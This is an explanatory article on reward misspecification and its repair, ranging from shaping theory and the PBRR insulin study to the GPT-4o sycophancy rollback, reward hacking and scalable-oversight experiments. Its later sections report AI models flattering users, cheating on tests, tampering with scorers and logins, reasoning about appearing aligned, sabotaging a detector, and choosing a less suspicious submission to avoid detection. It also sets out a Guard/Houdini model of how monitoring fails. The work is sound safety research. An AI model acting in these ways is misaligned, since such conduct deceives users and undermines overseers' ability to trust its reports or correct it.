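People also have to keep comparing behaviours as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the real aim. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

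Learning a reward from scratch also discards what the designers already know. A written reward for insulin dosing, like those researchers have written for sepsis care, may be wrong in one respect and right in several others. Keeping the written reward and adding something to it may take less effort, but many additions would not fix the fault.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are harmless to a reward that is already correct. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

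F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that this addition never changes which policies are best, whatever potentials the designer chooses. It holds for tasks that go on indefinitely or end in a state that the agent can't leave.

The reason is that the potentials along the way cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted additions come to

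(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

With γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of positions to a goal worth 100 points. It loses 1 point for every move before the last, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 point by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row also add 3 for a forward move, but they subtract 3 for a backward one, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before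 the addition. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported this problem in a simulated bicycle, which rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded it for heading towards the goal but not punished it for heading away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition that is not potential-based can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Someone training an agent on a correct reward wants to avoid that change, but someone repairing a faulty reward needs it. The best policy under the insulin agent's written reward neglects the patient, and a potential-based addition would preserve that policy. If both treatments start from the same state, the addition shifts −2 and −4 by the same amount, so cheap treatment stays 2 points ahead.

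*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for Q-learning, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as raising the agent's initial estimates by Φ. The designer is in effect giving the agent a first guess, which experience with the faulty reward will eventually override.

A corrective penalty therefore has to be of the other kind, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives examples of how such additions can go wrong. A bonus given at every step can lead an agent to drag out its task, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which runs score best. Whether a correction removes the bad behaviour without creating a new fault depends on the human judgements it is based on.

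### Learning a penalty from complaints

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes ITERS, an earlier repair method that uses complaints instead of comparisons. ITERS pauses training at intervals and takes the agent's ten best runs according to its current reward. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and gives a reason.

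In one test, an agent on a small grid gained 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each step forward, with no penalty for turning. It learned to turn on the spot forever. The user marked four turns in a row as unwanted and gave the turns as the reason. ITERS then generated 10,000 variations that kept the turns and randomised everything else, and trained a network to recognise similar behaviour. The network's output became a penalty, which grew each time the user marked the same behaviour again.

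The grid test needed 3 marked stretches on average, and a stock-ordering agent that placed too many orders needed about 4. A car that changed lanes too often needed 123, because it could do so in many ways. A program simulated the user in all three tests.

Gajcin and colleagues had to find the penalty's strength by trial and error. With a weak penalty, the car kept changing lanes. On the grid, the strongest penalty they tried took longer to work than a milder one, probably because it also discouraged good moves, as oversized penalties tend to.

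### Repairing the insulin reward step by step

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. The repaired reward is the written reward plus a correction g, which a neural network calculates for each step from the state, the action and the state that follows. At first g is zero. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Train an agent on the current version of the reward.
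2. Record how this agent behaves, and how a *reference policy* behaves. The reference is some existing way of doing the task, and it needn't be a good one.
3. Pair each record of the agent with each record of the reference, and ask which of the two is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers collected so far, add it to the written reward and start the next round.

In the insulin test, the reference policy was trained to imitate a few demonstrations by a standard automatic controller. Questions are most useful when they compare the agent with a reference, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward overrates. The agent's records are therefore likely to contain the fault, and the reference shows treatment without it.

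The loss for fitting g has three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

**L_pref** is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the repaired reward. It is small when the repaired reward ranks each pair as the person did. In the earlier example, minimising it pushes the reward for careful treatment above the reward for cheap treatment.

**L⁺** covers the pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over those pairs, where g(A) is the total correction over behaviour A. Suppose the written reward ranks a steady dose above an overdose that puts the patient in hospital, and the doctor agrees. Any correction to either behaviour then adds to the loss, so g stays close to zero where the written reward was working.

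**L⁻** applies to the pairs that the written reward got wrong, and penalises only corrections to the score of the behaviour that the person preferred. Raising the score of careful treatment by 4 adds 4² = 16 to the penalty. Raising it by 2 and lowering the score of cheap treatment by 2 adds 2² = 4, and lowering the score of cheap treatment by 4 adds nothing. All three corrections fit the doctor's answer equally well, so training favours lowering the score of cheap treatment.

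A test with tomato plants on a grid shows why it is better to lower the score of bad behaviour than to raise the score of good behaviour. The agent should water every plant, but a sprinkler square makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the written reward is high when the agent stands there. The reference policy waters only three plants, which is still better than none. When the researchers used L_pref alone, the squares that the reference policy visited gained a high score, so the agent learned to go there and ignored the other plants. Lowering the sprinkler's score leaves the other plants' scores unchanged, so the agent tries them next.

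This reasoning assumes that the written reward scores bad behaviour too highly and everything else roughly correctly. The insulin reward violates this assumption because it also penalises good care for costing money. The researchers therefore reduce λ₁ and λ₂ as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so that the answers can outweigh the assumption. Removing L⁻ did more damage than removing L⁺ in the insulin test, while removing L⁺ did more damage in a test on pandemic policy. In the remaining two tests, removing either one did no damage.

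### Results in four simulators

The four tests came from an existing collection of tasks in which agents exploit their rewards.

| Test | Fault in the written reward | What the agent learned to do | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin | Puts low treatment cost first | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
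| Traffic | Counts average speed, not journey time | Block the slip road so that cars on the motorway stay fast | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Counts plants that only look watered | Stay at the sprinkler | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods. One trained the agent on the written reward but penalised it for straying from the reference policy. Two learned a new reward from scratch, one of them by Christiano's method. The other two learned a correction to the written reward, but without L⁺ and L⁻.

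After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of all five alternatives in the insulin, pandemic and tomato tests. The insulin result took 3,042 comparisons. In the traffic test, PBRR only matched Christiano's method. Its final policy beat the reference policy in every test, and for insulin it came close to a policy trained directly on the true reward, a standard measure of the patient's health risk.

In the tomato test, the rival method from Christiano had learned after 1,800 comparisons that runs through more tomato squares were better, so it rewarded every step on a tomato square. The agent found one plant and stayed there, much as the racing boat kept circling its targets. Another rival, which learned a correction, also failed because it compared only the agent's own runs with each other. Its agent always headed for the sprinkler and passed the same three plants on the way, so the method learned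 to value those three but learned nothing about the rest.

PBRR worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. But in the tomato test, it fell far short of the best policy when the written reward was random. PBRR evidently needs a partly correct reward more than it needs a good reference policy.

PBRR can also stop too early. For example, the written reward might score four treatments 10, 8, 5 and 3, with the lowest-scoring one as the reference. The doctor prefers the reference to the first treatment, so PBRR lowers the first treatment's score and the agent moves to the second. The doctor prefers the second to the reference, which matches the written reward's ranking, so the repair ends. The agent never tries the treatment scored 5, even if it is the best. The researchers proved that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference,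 provided that the answers contain no errors and some other conditions hold. This guarantee is weak when the reference policy is random.

### No doctor made the comparisons

The main weakness of the insulin test is that no human took part. A program generated every answer from the true reward, with some random error, because so many expert answers would have cost too much. If a doctor needed a minute for each pair, one round of 1,521 comparisons would take about 25 hours, and the two rounds about 51. But the pairs in a round come from only 39 records of each policy, so a doctor could answer every comparison by ranking the 78 records, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't try.

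Doctors would also make different mistakes from the program. Its errors were random and most common when two records were nearly equal, while people can consistently prefer the worse behaviour because it looks better. Random errors can still do damage. In the tomato test, PBRR's results got worse when the researchers made these errors more frequent, so that a pair the program had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

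The simulated answers are also least like a real person's in the insulin test, where they stand in for a doctor's. Earlier research found that people comparing short clips judge how good the decisions were, given the situation, rather than simply adding up the rewards in each clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore compared whole runs in the other three tests, where adding up rewards is easier to defend. An insulin run has 5,760 steps and was too long for the computer's memory, so they cut each one into three parts and added up the rewards anyway.

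The researchers also chose some training settings, both for PBRR and for the methods it was compared with, using records from an agent trained on the true reward. A hospital with a faulty reward wouldn't have such an agent.

The main results come from three independent runs with different random choices. The researchers later added six more, with fewer rounds in every test except tomatoes. Across all nine runs, PBRR beat every rival by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of each test except traffic, and no rival significantly beat it after the first round of comparisons. The ranking of the methods is therefore fairly secure, at least for simulated answers.

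The repaired reward itself is less reliable, because it can fail when new agents are trained on it for longer. When the researchers tried this, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tests but eventually got worse in the insulin test. The comparisons had corrected the faults that agents found within the original training time, and the new agents apparently found others with further training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training any new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. Longer training would require more comparisons from the doctor.

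## Language models: user approval as reward and penalties for cheating

A program answered every question in the insulin test because expert answers cost too much. OpenAI, by contrast, gets free ratings of ChatGPT's replies from millions of users. In April 2025 it added those ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, the language model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

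In this kind of training, the language model is the agent and its reply is the action. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Engineers first train the model to imitate good replies written by people or other models. Then they give it a prompt, let it write several replies, rate each one, and adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The rating combines reward signals for whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

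### What the thumbs-up signal changed

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. The April update used those clicks as an additional reward signal. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the data are useful. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The update also changed other things, including the model's use of fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations.

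According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal rates a candid reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one. Adding the weighted thumbs-up signal raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.15, and some other change raises it by 0.10. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher, and training reinforces it. An engineer who tests the changes one at a time would miss this, because the candid reply still scores higher with either one alone.

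OpenAI called this an early assessment and published neither the weights nor a test that removed one change at a time. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so in general. The thumbs-up signal is therefore the most likely cause, but how much it contributed to the shift is unknown.

Besides complimenting users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

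### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's checks before releasing the update included offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and a model that agrees too readily with ordinary users passes them.

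OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. The users seemed to like it. One measure OpenAI used in such tests was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Because OpenAI had trained the model to earn approval, a good result showed that the training had worked but was very little evidence that approval was the right target.

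The only warning came from "vibe checks", OpenAI's name for the unscored conversations that experienced staff have with each new model before release. Some of them said this model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had put it on the list of things to look for. OpenAI relied on the model's good scores over the staff's vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

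OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step repaired the reward, because the new instructions changed the model's behaviour without any training and the rollback replaced the faulty policy with an older one.

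Human feedback was thus both the cause of the fault and the way OpenAI found it. Training added up the clicks automatically, and a click doesn't show whether the user liked a reply because it was right or because it was pleasant. The testers' remarks and the users' complaints went to people who could ask about the reasons for them. The clicks also judged one reply at a time, so they could miss a user who enjoyed each flattering answer but came to trust the product less. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and gave too little thought to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

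OpenAI then began treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B results look good. This is probably the most important change to its release process, because it lets a person's unexplained objection outweigh a good score. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to comment before a release. It said it would also revise how it collects feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which keeps user approval in the reward but tries to measure a better kind of approval.

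### Passing the tests without solving the problem

When a model is trained to program, it receives a task, writes code and earns a reward if the code passes a set of automatic tests. This seems safer than rewarding user approval, because a computer can check the result, but the tests are still a proxy for the working program the designers want. A model can pass by writing code that handles only the tested cases, or by interfering with the software that runs the tests so that it reports a success.

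MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what follows from this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took a language model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Claude's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that means "no errors", which the testing software recorded as a pass.

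The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They had not trained it to do anything else wrong, but when its cheating increased sharply during training, its scores got worse on every test of broader misbehaviour. It cooperated with people who had stated harmful aims. When it was asked harmless questions, such as what its goals were, about half its responses included reasoning about appearing well-behaved while holding other aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

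The usual explanation for such spillover is that a language model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so training that rewards cheating strengthens them all. The bad reward in the boat race only made the boat go round in circles, but a language model does many jobs, and what it learns from a coding task with a faulty test can affect the others.

The experiment shows that cheating on real training tasks was enough to produce the other effects. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating worked.

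### How the remedies compared

MacDiarmid and colleagues first tried ordinary safety training, which rewards the model for behaviour that people prefer in chat-style conversations. The model then behaved well in such conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it works through many steps with software tools. An overseer who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the problem was solved. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better.

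The other remedies dealt with the cheating itself.

| Change to training | Cheating | Wider misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the loopholes in the tests | Prevented | Did not develop |
| Penalise cheating heavily enough | Prevented, if the detector catches it | Did not develop |
| Tell the model that cheating is acceptable here | Continued, at a rate above 99% | Fell by 75–90% |

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes only the description of the task. During training, researchers add a line to the instructions saying that the model may exploit the tests, for example because this helps them find faults in the tests. The model still cheats almost every time, but it is now following instructions, so the training no longer strengthens the link between cheating and disobedience. Similarly, bluffing in a card game doesn't make someone a liar, because the rules allow it. Anthropic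 said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea separately. They asked for the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions so that the model would show less of it later, once the request was removed. They wanted such a method because better oversight can be too expensive or impossible, and developers then have to train with a signal they know to be flawed. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that in some cases the effect weakened when training made more passes through the same data.

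Closing the loophole is clearly the best of the three when it is possible, because the model then gets no reward for cheating and learns to write the program. Inoculation limits the damage from loopholes that nobody has found, but the model has still practised cheating instead of writing the program. A penalty is the middle option. It doesn't require fixing the tests, but someone or something has to recognise each cheat.

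### How often models cheat in 2026

Developers now publish figures on this in their system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives rates measured during training. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read samples from every stage of training and judge whether the agent had tried to obtain answers or hidden tests, and whether the attempt had earned a reward.

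| What the classifiers flagged | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating that earned a reward, in agentic coding | About 0.06% of episodes | 0.12–0.44% |
| Attempts to cheat, rewarded or not | About 20% | Up to about 28% |
| A final report that contradicts what the model did | 0.18% | 0.16–0.59% |

The first two rows cover different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough estimate, but it seems that no more than a few attempts in a thousand were rewarded. Some of the attempts may have been harmless, since whether it's wrong to look for an answer often depends on the task. Even so, the low rate of rewarded cheating reflects Anthropic's defences at least as much as the model's habits. The rate could be much higher if the same model faced weaker tests.

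Roughly the same thing happened in another part of the training, where the model operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A few tasks opened on a login page but gave the model no password, and it could earn the reward only by getting past the page. The training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords and, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Anthropic then built tests with login pages that the model had not seen in training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the password every time, as did every other released Claude model in the comparison. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the system in more serious ways. In a separate set of unfamiliar computer tasks, it cheated about 15% of the time.

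Cheating has also turned up in tests of dangerous capabilities. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model hacked the scoring system to always return a perfect score. In two more, it used unfair methods, such as administrator access to the correct answers, after considering whether this was ethical. In another case, it chose a less suspicious submission over a near-perfect one that was obviously the product of cheating, and its reasoning mentioned avoiding detection.

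METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other publicly released model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how cheating was treated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the higher figure counts cheating as success, and that discarding those attempts would have lost data from some of the most informative tasks. METR didn't regard any of the numbers as reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also reports that, in agentic coding, the model went beyond what the user had asked for more often than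 GPT-5.5 did.

Newer models may cheat less. In November, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average on a set of tasks with deliberate temptations, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement is hard to interpret because, on one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions began by announcing a test of behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work was done in a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a cheating rate measured in an obvious test may be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

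### What a penalty can't reach

All these rates count only detected cheating, and a penalty can only be applied to cheating that is detected. However large the penalty, a cheat that the detector misses earns the same reward as an honest solution, so training reinforces both equally. The penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever the detector flags, and unless the detector is always right, that differs from teaching it not to cheat. The penalty can also favour undetected misbehaviour.

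A better detector helps, but successful cheating is so rare that the detector's output is slow to check. At Mythos 5.1's rate of rewarded cheating, 100,000 training episodes would include 60 cheats. A detector that catches 90% of them would find 54. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the honest episodes, it would add about 1,000 false alarms. Training can tolerate these, since an honest episode loses only 1% of the penalty on average, but they make it harder for a person to find out what the model is doing. At five minutes per episode, reading everything the detector flagged would take about 88 hours, and only one flagged episode in 20 would contain a cheat.

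Anthropic set its classifier for false reports to flag only clear-cut cases, which keeps false alarms down but means that borderline cases count as honest. Many cases in computer tasks are borderline. A model that can't use one tool may find an unexpected way to do the same thing with another, and Anthropic found that its classifiers often failed to distinguish cheating from resourcefulness in such cases. People don't always agree on the distinction either. In the login tasks, a manual review fairly early in the training run showed what the reward was encouraging.

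Anthropic responded mainly by repairing the tasks. It audited every computer-use environment in the training mix and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it easy. It removed these from future training until it could fix them, and added new tasks meant to discourage cheating. This remedy worked best in the 2025 experiment, but Anthropic applied it after it had used the affected tasks to train Mythos 5.1.

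The openings had survived the original checks because Anthropic had tested the tasks with older models, which weren't capable enough to find them. It had also improved its checks without rechecking the older tasks. A loophole that no available model can find goes unnoticed until a more capable model begins training. Anthropic has since found that weaker models find more of these openings when given much more computing time and better instructions for the search, though they still miss some. In its September 2026 review of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic said that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

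## Judging answers that people cannot check themselves

Researchers used rewards learned from people's comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

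The people watching the robot hand couldn't see whether it was holding anything, so more hours of comparisons would only have reinforced the reward model's mistake. The overseers of the Atari games could improve safety by putting in more hours because they could recognise a catastrophe.

Asking more people to judge an answer doesn't necessarily help. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of judging correctly, their majority is right 65% of the time. If a convincing but wrong answer lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

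### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in language models, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

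Since people are too slow to score every attempt during training, the researchers used rewards that imitated human judgement. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and one on general votes on chatbot replies. For the programming task, the model received a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

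Real people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Task | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
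| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. The judges spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they hadn't become lazier. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model's faulty code was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and the code often passed them all.

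It is now doubtful that this result shows ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, although other researchers have cited it as evidence of that. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it couldn't have recognised a correct answer, and the model being trained couldn't learn to give one.

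When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the fault, with roughly 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a person with little time can't check a long document either. Their paper hadn't mentioned either choice.

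The critics are right that the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often get more reward by being correct. But it does show what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the answer. Training made the model more persuasive but no more accurate, and people accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers even with the passage in front of them.

### Critique, debate and smaller questions

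The main remedy is to give the overseer help from AI, an approach known as *scalable oversight*. It takes three common forms.

In *critique*, a model looks for faults in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. Confirming that line 40 of a program divides by zero is much easier than finding that line among 500.

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each copy is rewarded only for winning, so it gains by exposing the other's errors. In the robot hand example, one debater would claim that the hand was holding the object, and the other could point out that the hand was only in front of it. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

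In *task decomposition*, a model splits a question into parts that a person can check, such as the separate factual claims in a paragraph, and then combines the answers.

The helper can also be wrong, and it may be a copy of the system that the person is trying to judge. A critic can invent faults, and every part of an answer can look sound even if the model has left out the part that matters. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether people judge answers better with such help.

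### Where debate helped

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. For one group, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns each of up to 100 words, and the group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to defend either the right or the wrong answer. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

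An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor for a training signal. In the earlier penalty example, where a shortcut earns 10 and honest work earns 6, no penalty works if the overseer identifies each correctly only 57.6% of the time. But combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. At 65.3%, a penalty between about 13 and 17 would work in that example. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

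Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with 68 people who held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged. When the single adviser argued for a wrong answer against someone who had started with the right one, that person abandoned the right answer about half the time.

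Both experiments compare debate with a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time, which is a weak alternative. A real system usually gives the answer it scores as most likely to be correct, and is often right, so the useful comparison is between debate and a person who accepts whatever the system says.

### Where help failed

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made that comparison. They told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and it was in fact right on 75% of the questions. In one experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Their final answers were 71% accurate, so they would have done better to accept every answer the model gave. Reading arguments for both sides beforehand didn't improve their overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong.

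In a longer experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on surgery, law and the same invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

The research comes to about 1,700 hours at 20 minutes a question, and people were no more accurate after it than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. It also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

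These models are old, but errors in newer ones may be harder to catch. People in the first experiment who correctly overruled GPT-3.5 often did so because their questions had led it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work on a model whose errors are consistent.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

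The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI system's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than with no help. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and it raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. A short debate between two AI-written arguments made no difference.

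Once individuals had gained enough experience to reach 82.7% accuracy unaided, even the quotations, which had been the best form of help, no longer made them more accurate. Showing verdicts with confidence scores made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that CriticGPT, an AI critic that finds bugs in code, did better than people working alone, but people using it did no better than the critic by itself.

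The largest test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), involved 416 people and 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Unaided people and Claude Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

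Help from AI made people's mistakes more like the AI's. On questions the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, and from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini split the task into parts. Gemini was meant to leave people the uncertain parts, but on one set of questions it had already filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

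Overall accuracy hid this change, because people also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. That tradeoff is bad for oversight. People without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people with the two kinds of help. In the penalty example's terms, the overseer penalised honest work less often but also caught fewer shortcuts. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the difference. The pattern fits *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

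### Modelling a weaker overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each AI model received separate ratings for the two roles, calculated from wins and losses as in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

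p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once further ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the overseer and the model being overseen. In their debate game, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, which favours the overseer. In a game where the overseen model had to hide a fault in a program, hiding improved faster than detection.

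If the gap is too wide for one overseer, a trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. Each step is easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with that ability. The best number of steps then depends on how much easier it is to guard than to escape:

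| Guard's advantage at equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% |

A chain of overseers makes oversight worse when guarding has no advantage. When guarding has a large advantage, a short chain helps, but too many steps reduce the gain.

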